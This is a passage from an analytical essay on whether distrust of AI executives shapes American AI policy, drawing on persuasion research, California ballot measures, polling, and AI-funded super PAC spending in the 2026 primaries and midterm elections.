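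| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Gist of the statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen (investor) | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

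Voters didn't know who was speaking when Altman's statement came in 22 points behind the Pope's, so distrust of Altman can't explain the gap. The Pope's statement is also very hard to disagree with. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's statement, compared with 31% for Andreessen's, so an AI executive's message can be fairly popular when nobody knows whose it is. The researchers would have tested something close to premise 4 if they had shown the names to a random half of the voters. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes preemption and chose the statements.

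### When people listen to a speaker

A theory from political science gives some support to the second column of invented results. Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out a model he developed with Mathew McCubbins. A listener has to choose between two options without knowing which is better for her. A speaker, who may be lying, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She estimates the probability that he shares her interests (c) and the probability that he knows which option is better (k).

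If a listener is going to act on what a speaker says, a knowledgeable speaker will tell the truth if he shares her interests and lie if his interests conflict with hers. It therefore makes sense for her to follow his advice only if she thinks he is more likely than not to share her interests and there is some chance that he is knowledgeable. Otherwise she should ignore him and choose as she would have without his advice.

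In the model, a listener can't gain by doing the opposite of what a distrusted speaker advises, because a speaker who expected that would change his advice. This fits lobbying badly, because a company that spends millions supporting a bill can't pretend to oppose it. Its support might therefore be a useful warning to people who think the company's interests conflict with their own.

In the model, three other things can make up for a lack of trust: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will check the claim, or a cost to the speaker of making it. Lupia and McCubbins tested the first two in a laboratory, where people earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly and received advice from someone who might profit from their mistakes. When the penalty or the chance of a check was high enough, people followed the advice and benefited from it. This suggests that a distrusted AI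 company could gain more from outside inspection and legal penalties than from improving its chief executive's image. The voluntary accord of September 2026 provides for inspection but not penalties.

Lupia and McCubbins also ran a survey experiment with 1,464 people, much like the one premise 4 needs. A fifth of respondents heard about no talk show host. The rest heard that either the conservative host Rush Limbaugh or the liberal host Phil Donahue supported or opposed spending money on prisons. Lupia concludes that a host's influence depended on whether people thought he was knowledgeable and usually agreed with them, and that ideology mattered only through those perceptions. However, respondents rated the host after hearing his position, so some may have thought better of him because they liked what he said about prisons.

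### What voters did when they knew what insurers wanted

In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated measures about car insurance. Insurers spent more than $60 million, much of it against Proposition 103, a rate-cutting plan supported by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters to find out whether knowing which side the insurers were on was an adequate shortcut for people who knew little about the measures.

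He found that poorly informed voters who knew the insurers' position voted much like well-informed ones. On Proposition 103, the two groups were within a percentage point of each other, while poorly informed voters who didn't know the insurers' position differed from the well-informed by 49 points. With a stricter way of scoring voters' knowledge, these gaps are about 3 and 36 points, so the pattern holds but is weaker.

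For premise 4, this is evidence that voters use an unpopular industry's position to decide how to vote. It isn't proof, because voters weren't randomly assigned to know the insurers' position. Those who knew it may have differed in other ways, such as by having paid more attention to Nader.

Lupia also interviewed only voters in the Los Angeles area, where the insurers' campaign did badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* reported that the advertising had convinced many voters elsewhere that the measure might raise their rates. Prop. 103 still passed narrowly, and the insurers' own measures failed. The same day, voters approved a cigarette tax that the tobacco industry had spent more than $16 million opposing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests*.

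A later study partly confirmed Lupia's finding. In 2008, California voted on Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities opposed it. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego. They found that voters who knew the utilities' position voted much like voters who knew the basic facts, but neither kind of knowledge made people more likely to vote in line with their own views on energy. Far more supporters of renewable energy voted no than opponents voted yes, perhaps because people tend to reject a complicated measure when in doubt. This habit makes it easier for a company to defeat a measure than to pass its own.

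In 2010 the insurer Mercury General gave about $16 million to support California's Proposition 17, which would have let insurers charge drivers according to whether they had kept up their coverage. The measure lost by 52% to 48%. In Consumer Watchdog's *California Voters Reject Mercury General-Funded Ballot Question*, Jamie Court, who leads the group, said the result showed that voters don't trust the insurance industry. But Court had campaigned against the measure, and voters had another good reason to reject it, since drivers with a gap in their coverage could have ended up paying more.

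Mercury's chairman, George Joseph, spent another $16 million in 2012 on a similar measure, Proposition 33. Opponents raised about $200,000, yet about 55% of voters rejected the measure, according to Claims Journal's *California Voters Reject Bid to Change Insurance Rate-Setting* (2012).

### Proposition 22

In contrast to these cases, Californians passed a measure in November 2020 that large companies had written for their own benefit. Under a state law that took effect in January 2020, many drivers for Uber, Lyft and DoorDash would probably have counted as employees, with rights to overtime and sick leave. The companies wrote Proposition 22 to keep the drivers as independent contractors with a smaller package of benefits. They spent more than $200 million on it, about ten times as much as their opponents, and won with 59% of the vote.

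Voters very likely knew who was behind the measure. California requires ballot measure campaigns to name their largest funders in their advertisements, and the ballot title stated that the measure exempted app-based companies from providing employee benefits to certain drivers.

Money must have helped, but it can't fully explain the result, because Joseph had a much bigger spending advantage over his opponents and lost. What the companies were asking for probably mattered more. Proposition 22 would largely preserve a service that millions of people used, and the companies warned that fares would rise and rides would become scarcer if it failed. Their advertisements also featured drivers who said they wanted to stay independent. Mercury, by contrast, could offer savings to some motorists only by charging others more.

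This result is consistent with Lupia and McCubbins's model, in which listeners consider whether the speaker shares their interests on the specific choice they face. A passenger who distrusts Uber in general may still share its interest in cheap rides. Under this model, general distrust of a company would matter less than whether voters stand to gain from its request.

Proposition 22's passage shows that a company can win a public vote on its own legal duties when voters know what it wants. Premise 4 could still be true, because the measure might have won by more if voters had liked its backers better. OpenAI and Google would have a harder time winning support for a law that overrides state AI rules, because ChatGPT's users wouldn't notice any benefit. A company fighting a rule that would remove a popular feature could copy Uber's campaign more closely.

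### How much the argument matters

In *Persuasion with Precision* (May 2026), the consultancy Teneo tested which arguments for AI persuade people in Britain. The polling firm FocalData asked 2,004 adults whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK. About a sixth, chosen at random, answered without reading anything first. The others each read one of five arguments, about 150 words long, before answering.

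| Argument | Support for increasing use of AI |
|---|---|
| None (control group, 325 people) | 45% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% |
| AI can be developed and used safely and responsibly | 45% |

With groups of this size, the margin of error for a difference from the control group is about 7.6 points, before accounting for weighting. The 11-point effect of the public services argument is therefore probably real, even though testing five arguments gave Teneo more chances of a lucky result. Readers who liked the argument mostly mentioned the National Health Service (NHS), particularly shorter waiting times.

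Teneo's claim that only this argument changed minds is too strong. The argument about everyday life raised support by 7 points, just short of the margin of error, and the 4-point difference between the two arguments could easily be chance.

The safety argument, that clear rules and strong safeguards could manage the risks, is the most relevant to regulation. Of those who read it, 63% found it believable, about as many as for the public services argument, but readers were no more supportive of AI than people who had read nothing. So even a speaker everyone believed might not gain support by reassuring people.

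Teneo sells communications advice to companies, so it benefits from the conclusion that the right message can win the argument over AI. It also benefits from its finding that only about one in five technology professionals could pick the winning argument, which is no better than guessing. Random assignment makes the main result more credible than the marketing claims that accompany it. However, Teneo measured opinion immediately after people read the text, without presenting opposing arguments, and it asked about the use of AI, not about any law.

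Teneo also attributed none of the arguments to a speaker. The argument about public services might get less support if Altman or Pichai made it, especially if it involved patients' records. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) found the British public almost evenly divided, with a 7-point gap, on sharing NHS data with tech companies to improve services. Opponents may object to sharing the data with anyone.

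### Executives who ask for limits

A distrusted speaker can sometimes gain credibility by arguing against his own interest. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous enough to need strict rules. Because such rules would cost an AI company money, she thinks its chief executive would call for them 40% of the time if they were needed and only 5% of the time if they weren't. When he does call for them, the probability that they are needed rises to

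(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

Now suppose she suspects that strict rules would hurt his smaller rivals more than his own company. She therefore raises the chance that he would ask for them even if they weren't needed from 5% to 30%. After the same statement, she is now only 57% confident that the rules are needed. The more she believes the request will hurt his company, the more credible he is to her, and Verasight's 43% suggests that many Americans don't believe such requests hurt AI companies much.

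Their suspicion has some basis. A rule that costs $5 million a year to comply with would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% from one with $50 million. *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows* notes that critics have long accused Google, Microsoft and OpenAI of supporting regulation to lock out smaller competitors.

But a rule can exempt small companies, and how large companies respond to such a rule is revealing. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Altman had said advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us", yet no major AI company supported the bill in mid-August 2024, according to The Nation (2024). Google and Meta strongly opposed it, while others asked for a weaker version or let trade associations speak for them. Musk endorsed the bill later that month, and after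 legislators amended it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor then vetoed it.

Judging by the companies' reactions, their executives seem to want regulation in principle but dislike most of the bills that would impose it. The reactions don't fit the idea that the companies want rules to burden smaller rivals, since this bill would have mainly burdened the companies themselves. Neither motive is a strong reason to trust them.

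OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken opposite sides on state bills. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers of frontier models from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, the California transparency law, which OpenAI opposed. Their records on actual bills make Anthropic's calls for regulation more convincing than OpenAI's, though Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 would have overridden SB 53.

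The September 2026 call for a slowdown is harder to judge. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman also said OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic on outside evaluators.

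Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). (SpaceXAI is Musk's AI company.) Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, but it lets a company slow down by itself, and the plaintiffs don't object to that. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together.

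Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the executives' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs can present Amodei's remark as a sign that the companies knew the law was a problem. But agreeing in public that AI should slow down isn't necessarily the same as making an agreement to slow it, and the case may depend on that difference.

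A call for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors. If all the leading companies slow down together, each keeps its customers and saves money on computing, so they may lose little by making the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

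An executive who sincerely feared AI would also have reason to want a joint slowdown, since slowing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Senior employees of several AI companies had made this point in July, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort. A request for binding limits, with outside checks and penalties, would be better evidence of sincerity than a request for permission to talk to competitors.

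The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if companies controlled safety through private agreements. He accepts the executives' warning but rejects their remedy because he distrusts them. If many voters reason as he does, executives who warn about AI will increase support for regulation without gaining much influence over the rules.

### Speaking through others

If a company's name does put people off, the company can have someone else make the case, usually a trade association. In a 2025 submission on federal AI policy, the association TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, but Anthropic's own submission didn't mention preempting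 state laws. A member can therefore benefit from a request it hasn't made itself, or find its association asking for something it doesn't want.

In late 2025, a group of technology companies joined academic institutions in paying for advertisements against New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of large models to have safety plans. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) put the cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 and reported that more than two million people may have seen the advertisements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version of the bill, though such a small campaign probably had little to do with the changes. Some of the academics may have sincerely objected to the bill, even though companies helped pay for the campaign.

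Small firms and workers are particularly attractive allies. Small business came top of Gallup's list in 2026, far ahead of large technology companies, and Uber and Lyft relied on their drivers in 2020. But popular allies are not always enough. The campaign for Proposition 17, which Mercury paid for almost entirely, publicised support from 100 organisations and still lost.

Advocates of regulation also work through groups, and their opponents try to use the connections against them. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) describes how two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, promoted AI bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. It emphasises their staffing and financial ties to the left, which could put off Republican legislators who might otherwise like the bills.

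Nobody seems to have measured how much support an AI proposal loses when people learn who is paying for the campaign. A simple experiment could test this by giving three groups the same argument. The first group would be told it came from an organization such as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, with no mention of money. The second would see the same attribution with the words "sponsored by OpenAI" added, and the third would be told the argument came directly from OpenAI. If support were lower in the second group than in the third, OpenAI would have done better to make the argument in its own name than through a coalition it was known to fund.

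Opponents can also criticize a position's backer without revealing anything new. In Britain, Stone found that presenting AI regulation as a way to limit the power of tech billionaires appealed to both Green voters and a majority of Reform UK voters. It was the only argument he tested that appealed to both groups.

Legislators are harder to fool about who is behind a campaign, because they deal with lobbyists regularly and their staff can look up disclosures. Lupia points out that most legislators also rely on shortcuts for most bills, so a company's name may influence them as well. But a senator who knows that OpenAI or Meta wants a bill may still welcome a coalition of parents or small firms, because he can mention a more popular group when he explains his vote.

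## Whether voters punish candidates backed by AI companies

Premise 5 is that voters act on their views of AI executives and that legislators expect them to. A voter may distrust Altman, want stricter rules and still vote for a candidate OpenAI's president has helped, because she agrees with that candidate about taxes or abortion. A candidate loses votes over AI money only if people learn about it and care enough to change their vote.

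### What voters say they would do

In an April 2026 poll for POLITICO, Americans chose between hypothetical candidates. They were much less likely to pick one whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a repost of POLITICO's article. They also tended to favour candidates backed by an environmental group. Public First, the firm that ran the poll, is separate from the super PAC network of the same name.

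The question included each group's goals, so the answers may reflect views on regulation rather than distrust of the donors. Public First, a super PAC network that wants stricter rules, is also funded largely by AI money. The poll therefore doesn't show that people reject AI companies' money as such.

A hypothetical choice also exaggerates how many votes would change. Respondents learned who backed each candidate, but in the same poll only 9% had heard of Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. When asked which interest was spending most on the midterms, the largest group of respondents wrongly said oil and gas. Real candidates also have a party, and most people decide their vote on that basis before any advertisement appears.

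Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose 30% of people would switch candidates over AI money if they knew about it and had no other reason to prefer either one. In a real race, perhaps 20% of voters hear about the money, and 10% of those are undecided enough to be moved. The share who switch is then

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006

or 0.6% of voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 1.2 points. That could decide a very close race, but it is far less than the 30% in the hypothetical question.

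In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported on a later poll, in which voters in important states objected more to AI money than to money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. The comparison is striking because AIPAC's spending had already become a liability in Democratic primaries. But the poll still measures what people say when a pollster raises the subject.

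### How much AI matters at the ballot box

Premise 5 also depends on the salience of AI, or how much it affects people's votes. The Rainey Center poll that Harbath describes found that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. This doesn't show how salient AI is, because respondents could call any number of other things essential too, and some may have been thinking mainly about jobs. A pollster can learn where AI ranks only by making people choose between it and issues such as prices, immigration and health care.

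Campaign spending gives a rough idea of whether voters punish candidates backed by AI companies, because campaigns pay for the messages they expect to win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding tech companies to account, but found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against Big Tech and wants Democrats to keep using the message, but it reasonably points out that campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it.

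Tech Oversight estimates that these advertisements cost about $60 million. Outside groups alone spent $3.69 billion on the year's House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so the tech advertisements cost less than 2% as much. Democrats evidently thought the message was worth using in many places, but it was a small part of what voters saw.

Most of the advertisements linked Big Tech and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A voter angry about her electricity bill may therefore vote against a candidate friendly to AI companies even if AI is not her main concern, and her decision would have little to do with whether she trusts Altman. This makes AI more dangerous for the companies as an election issue than its rank among voters' concerns suggests.

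Data centres do seem to affect how people vote. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day in November. A ballot measure covers one subject, so voters don't have to weigh it against a candidate's party. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres also influenced important races between candidates.

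Attacking a candidate over AI didn't always work. In Utah's June primary, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge proposed data centre. Moore declined to oppose the project, stressed the importance of data centres to national security, and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

### Two networks that want different laws

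AI companies and their executives funded two main networks of super PACs in 2026, each with one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. The totals below, from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, cover the networks' spending for and against federal candidates, as reported in filings up to 11 November.

| Network | What it wants | Main sources of money | Democratic arm | Republican arm | Total |
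|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national framework | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $19.7 million (Think Big) | $16.3 million (American Mission) | $36.0 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Public First Action, a nonprofit funded largely by Anthropic; employees of AI companies | $18.9 million (Jobs and Democracy) | $7.9 million (Defending Our Values) | $26.8 million |

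Stan reported that Andreessen and Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

Anthropic's connection with Public First is less direct. The company has said that its gifts to Public First Action can't be used on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Yet the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). Even if none of this came from Anthropic, the company's gifts could pay for the nonprofit's other work and free more of its other donations for elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network's bipartisan super PAC.

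Other AI groups spent money, including the Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. Stan put all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, about 2% of what outside groups spent on congressional races.

The networks want different laws, so an AI company may benefit when a candidate backed by AI money loses. Molly White, an independent researcher, told NPR that the networks' rivalry resembled the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic (WYSU, 2026).

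### The spring primaries

Leading the Future began well in the House primaries on 3 March. It spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans, Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and all three won. All three seats leaned Republican, so *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (Axios, 2026) described their election in November as almost guaranteed.

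Trump's endorsement may well have helped Steinmann more than the $500,000 of advertising did. Public First was less successful that night. It spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, who finished only about 1,000 votes ahead and faced a recount. Three of its candidates in Texas went to runoffs.

Two weeks later, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*). Crypto groups had the largest losses. The crypto network Fairshake spent more than $10 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination, but she won it.

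The AI networks opposed each other in one Illinois House district. Leading the Future's Think Big spent over $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, while Public First's Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million attacking him. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, but he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, so voters had a reason to reject him unrelated to AI.

Most of the groups' ads in Illinois didn't mention AI or crypto either. They promised resistance to Trump and support for liberal policies. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the industries were so new to politics that people had not yet formed clear opinions of them.

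### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive contest over AI that year was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $15.0 million supporting him. Total support from groups favouring AI safety was $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

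Bores came second of five candidates, a few thousand votes behind Micah Lasher, who won with 39%. Leading the Future had defeated its main target, but after winning, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its attacks brought him within reach of a seat in Congress. The attacks certainly made Bores better known. But $15 million of friendly advertising would also raise the standing of a little-known candidate, and Calvin had reason to prefer the explanation that would discourage the industry from similar attacks.

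The result is no better evidence that voters punish candidates backed by AI money. Bores lost after one network spent more supporting him than it spent on anyone else, but the other network paid for attacks on him. Voters who disliked AI executives could have turned against him because Anthropic's allies supported him, or towards him because OpenAI's president was funding the attacks, and the result doesn't show how many did either.

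The race seems to have changed how Leading the Future behaved. A person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to a news report that Encode AI republished. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. They may also have decided that spending in safe seats was a cheaper way to win allies in Congress.

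### The November election

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race, where it supported Republican Darline Graham, than on any other competitive general-election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. PaidForPolitics estimates that American Mission alone spent $2.3 million supporting Graham, while Stan estimates that she had $4.8 million in AI money behind her.

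Buckhout also lost, to the Democratic incumbent Don Davis, although new boundaries had made the North Carolina district more favourable to Republicans. The seat had looked almost certain to go to a candidate friendly to Leading the Future. This race came unusually close to testing premise 5, because Buckhout's opponents told voters about the AI money supporting her. Tech Oversight describes an advertisement attacking her for accepting AI super PAC support, and the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

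These defeats are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for AI companies' backing, because Republicans were also losing in places where AI money played little or no part. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) lists at least seven Republican Senate seats that Democrats took, including those in Texas and Kansas.

The day after the election, White (2026) reviewed twelve competitive races with a known winner in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Democrats won eight of the nine races that involved AI groups. The exception was Nebraska, where the Republican senator Pete Ricketts beat an independent. Democrats also won all three races that involved only crypto money.

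The results did not obviously depend on which AI network was involved. In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First had spent $960,000 helping Republican Rhett Marques win his primary. Marques still lost, even though new boundaries favoured Republicans there too. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First spent $600,000 opposing the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who also lost. A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the AI money.

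White also calculated that the crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto groups in the Ohio Senate race, which drew more than $64 million. Excluding Ohio, the groups spent more on winners than on losers.

### Why a win rate proves little

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in real doubt.

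Fairshake's side won 84 of 92 races. A group that backed the same 74 favourites and chose sides in the other 18 races by tossing a coin would expect to win 83. Fairshake's overall record is therefore almost no evidence of whether its money helped.

The same caution applies to the AI networks. In the general-election races that PaidForPolitics counted as decided by mid-November, 69% of Leading the Future's money and 77% of Public First's went to the winning side. These figures can't show that voters preferred Public First's position on AI, because its figure covers only $1.1 million of spending and both networks chose mostly safe seats.

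A win rate also can't show what voters were approving. If a super PAC campaigns in a Democratic primary on a promise to fight Trump, neither a win nor a loss for its candidate shows whether voters want to override state AI laws.

To measure the effect of AI money, a researcher would need to estimate how each candidate would have done without it. One way is to compare each result with the district's usual vote, then compare candidates who had AI money with similar candidates who had none. Suppose Republicans with AI money did 8 points worse than usual, and similar Republicans without it did 7 points worse. The money's estimated effect would be a loss of 1 point, even if many of the Republicans who had it lost their races.

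This method works only if the two sets of candidates are alike. Super PACs prefer likely winners, which makes their money look more effective than it is. They may also spend more on allies who are at risk of losing, which makes the money look less effective than it is.

Random assignment would avoid the problem. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let political scientists choose at random where and when its television ads began. They found that the ads raised his support considerably, but the gain faded within a week or two.

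Even an experiment like that would combine two effects of AI money, any votes gained through advertising and any lost when voters learn who paid for it. To separate them, a researcher could take neighbourhoods that had all seen the same advertisements, send leaflets naming the donors to a random selection of them, and compare how neighbourhoods with and without leaflets voted.

### When voters learn who paid

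Political scientists have run simpler versions of this test in surveys, though not with AI companies as donors. For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from an outside group and told some of them about the group's donors. They concluded that voters may discount such an ad when they know more about the financial interests behind it.

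Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler compared candidates' advertisements with those from unfamiliar groups in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015). Without information about donors, the groups' advertisements were more effective. When the donors were revealed, the two kinds were about equally effective.

These results give premise 5 some support, since people reacted to information about who had paid. But in the second experiment, disclosure only reduced the effectiveness of a group's advertisement to that of a candidate's own, and candidates spend billions on their own advertisements because they expect them to work. An AI company could therefore still gain from its spending after voters learned about it, even if it gained less.

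*Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), also by Dowling and Wichowsky, found that voters punish a candidate less for an attack on an opponent when a party or group makes it, probably because many don't connect the candidate with the group's advertising.

People in these experiments read about the donors around the time they saw the advertisement. Voters in 2026 would usually have seen only a name such as Think Big or Jobs and Democracy, with nothing to suggest a link to AI. Someone who looked up the donors to Jobs and Democracy would find Public First Action, and then have to find out who funds it. Viral Trends Report quotes Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, as saying that many people don't judge the money until they realise where it comes from.

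Opponents can tell voters about a candidate's backing from AI companies. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, advised his party in the same article to make the industry's spending an issue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied the White House over an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the Utah state Senate, and won in June. His victory shows that a Republican can attack the industry and still win, but it does not show that the attacks won him votes.

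### The crypto industry's success

The commentators' argument is hard to reconcile with crypto, because Congress passed a law the industry wanted even though the public distrusts the industry. In POLITICO's poll, nearly half of Americans said they would trust a traditional bank with their money more than a cryptocurrency platform, while 17% said the opposite. Fairshake entered the 2024 election with money from the trading platform Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped fund Leading the Future.

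Fairshake threatened to spend against politicians who opposed crypto, and then did. It spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Senate candidate Katie Porter of California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, according to The Argument, a magazine. All three lost. Leading the Future's founders copied this approach.

In July 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against the dollar. The Senate had passed it 68 to 30, and without the 18 Democrats who voted in favour, the bill would have fallen short of the 60 votes usually needed.

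Crypto's unpopularity evidently didn't prevent this. Few people choose candidates based on crypto policy, and the industry did nothing to change that. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* noted that the industry's advertisements in the 2026 campaign don't try to persuade voters that crypto is important. A senator risked little with the public by supporting the bill, but might have faced a $40 million campaign for opposing it.

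Fear of Fairshake can't explain every vote. Trump wanted the law, and its requirement that issuers back stablecoins with reserves gave some Democrats their own reason to support it. It also isn't clear that Fairshake's spending caused Sherrod Brown's defeat. Brown lost by less than 4 points in 2024, while his party's presidential candidate lost Ohio to Trump by 11. But legislators could fear the spending without proof that it had worked.

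In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from its reputation for winning, which the result has damaged. The Ohio result may make politicians less afraid of the next threat, but it doesn't prove that voters punished crypto, because Democrats won in many other Republican-held states.

Leading the Future never acquired the same reputation. Its attack on Bores cleared the way for another supporter of the RAISE Act, and its largest bet on a competitive race in November failed. Stan reported that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network also faces a well-funded opponent from within the AI industry, so a legislator who defies OpenAI's allies can hope for help from Anthropic's allies.

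Leading the Future may still have bought some goodwill. Its Democratic arm spent about $11.5 million supporting Democrats, not counting the money spent against Bores, and their party will control the next Congress. Some of these Democrats, including Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle of New York, already sit in the House and can vote on state AI laws now, while any newcomers must wait until January 2027. Many ran in districts where a Republican has almost no chance, so they have more reason to worry about a primary challenger who makes an issue of AI money than about the general election.

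## What happened to the request to override state AI laws

Much of the AI industry has pressed hardest for Congress to override state AI laws, and the new Democratic majority will inherit that request. OpenAI, Google and several trade associations have wanted this since 2025, and the White House has backed it, but Congress had not agreed by early December 2026. So far, the commentators' conclusion holds for this request, which has been hard to enact. Their explanation is less certain, because preemption faced obstacles besides distrust of AI executives, and its supporters also pursued it through channels that don't require legislators' votes.

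### Ceilings, floors and moratoriums

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify which state laws it is overriding. If it doesn't, a judge may have to decide whether the federal and state laws conflict. A president alone can't override state law, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress.

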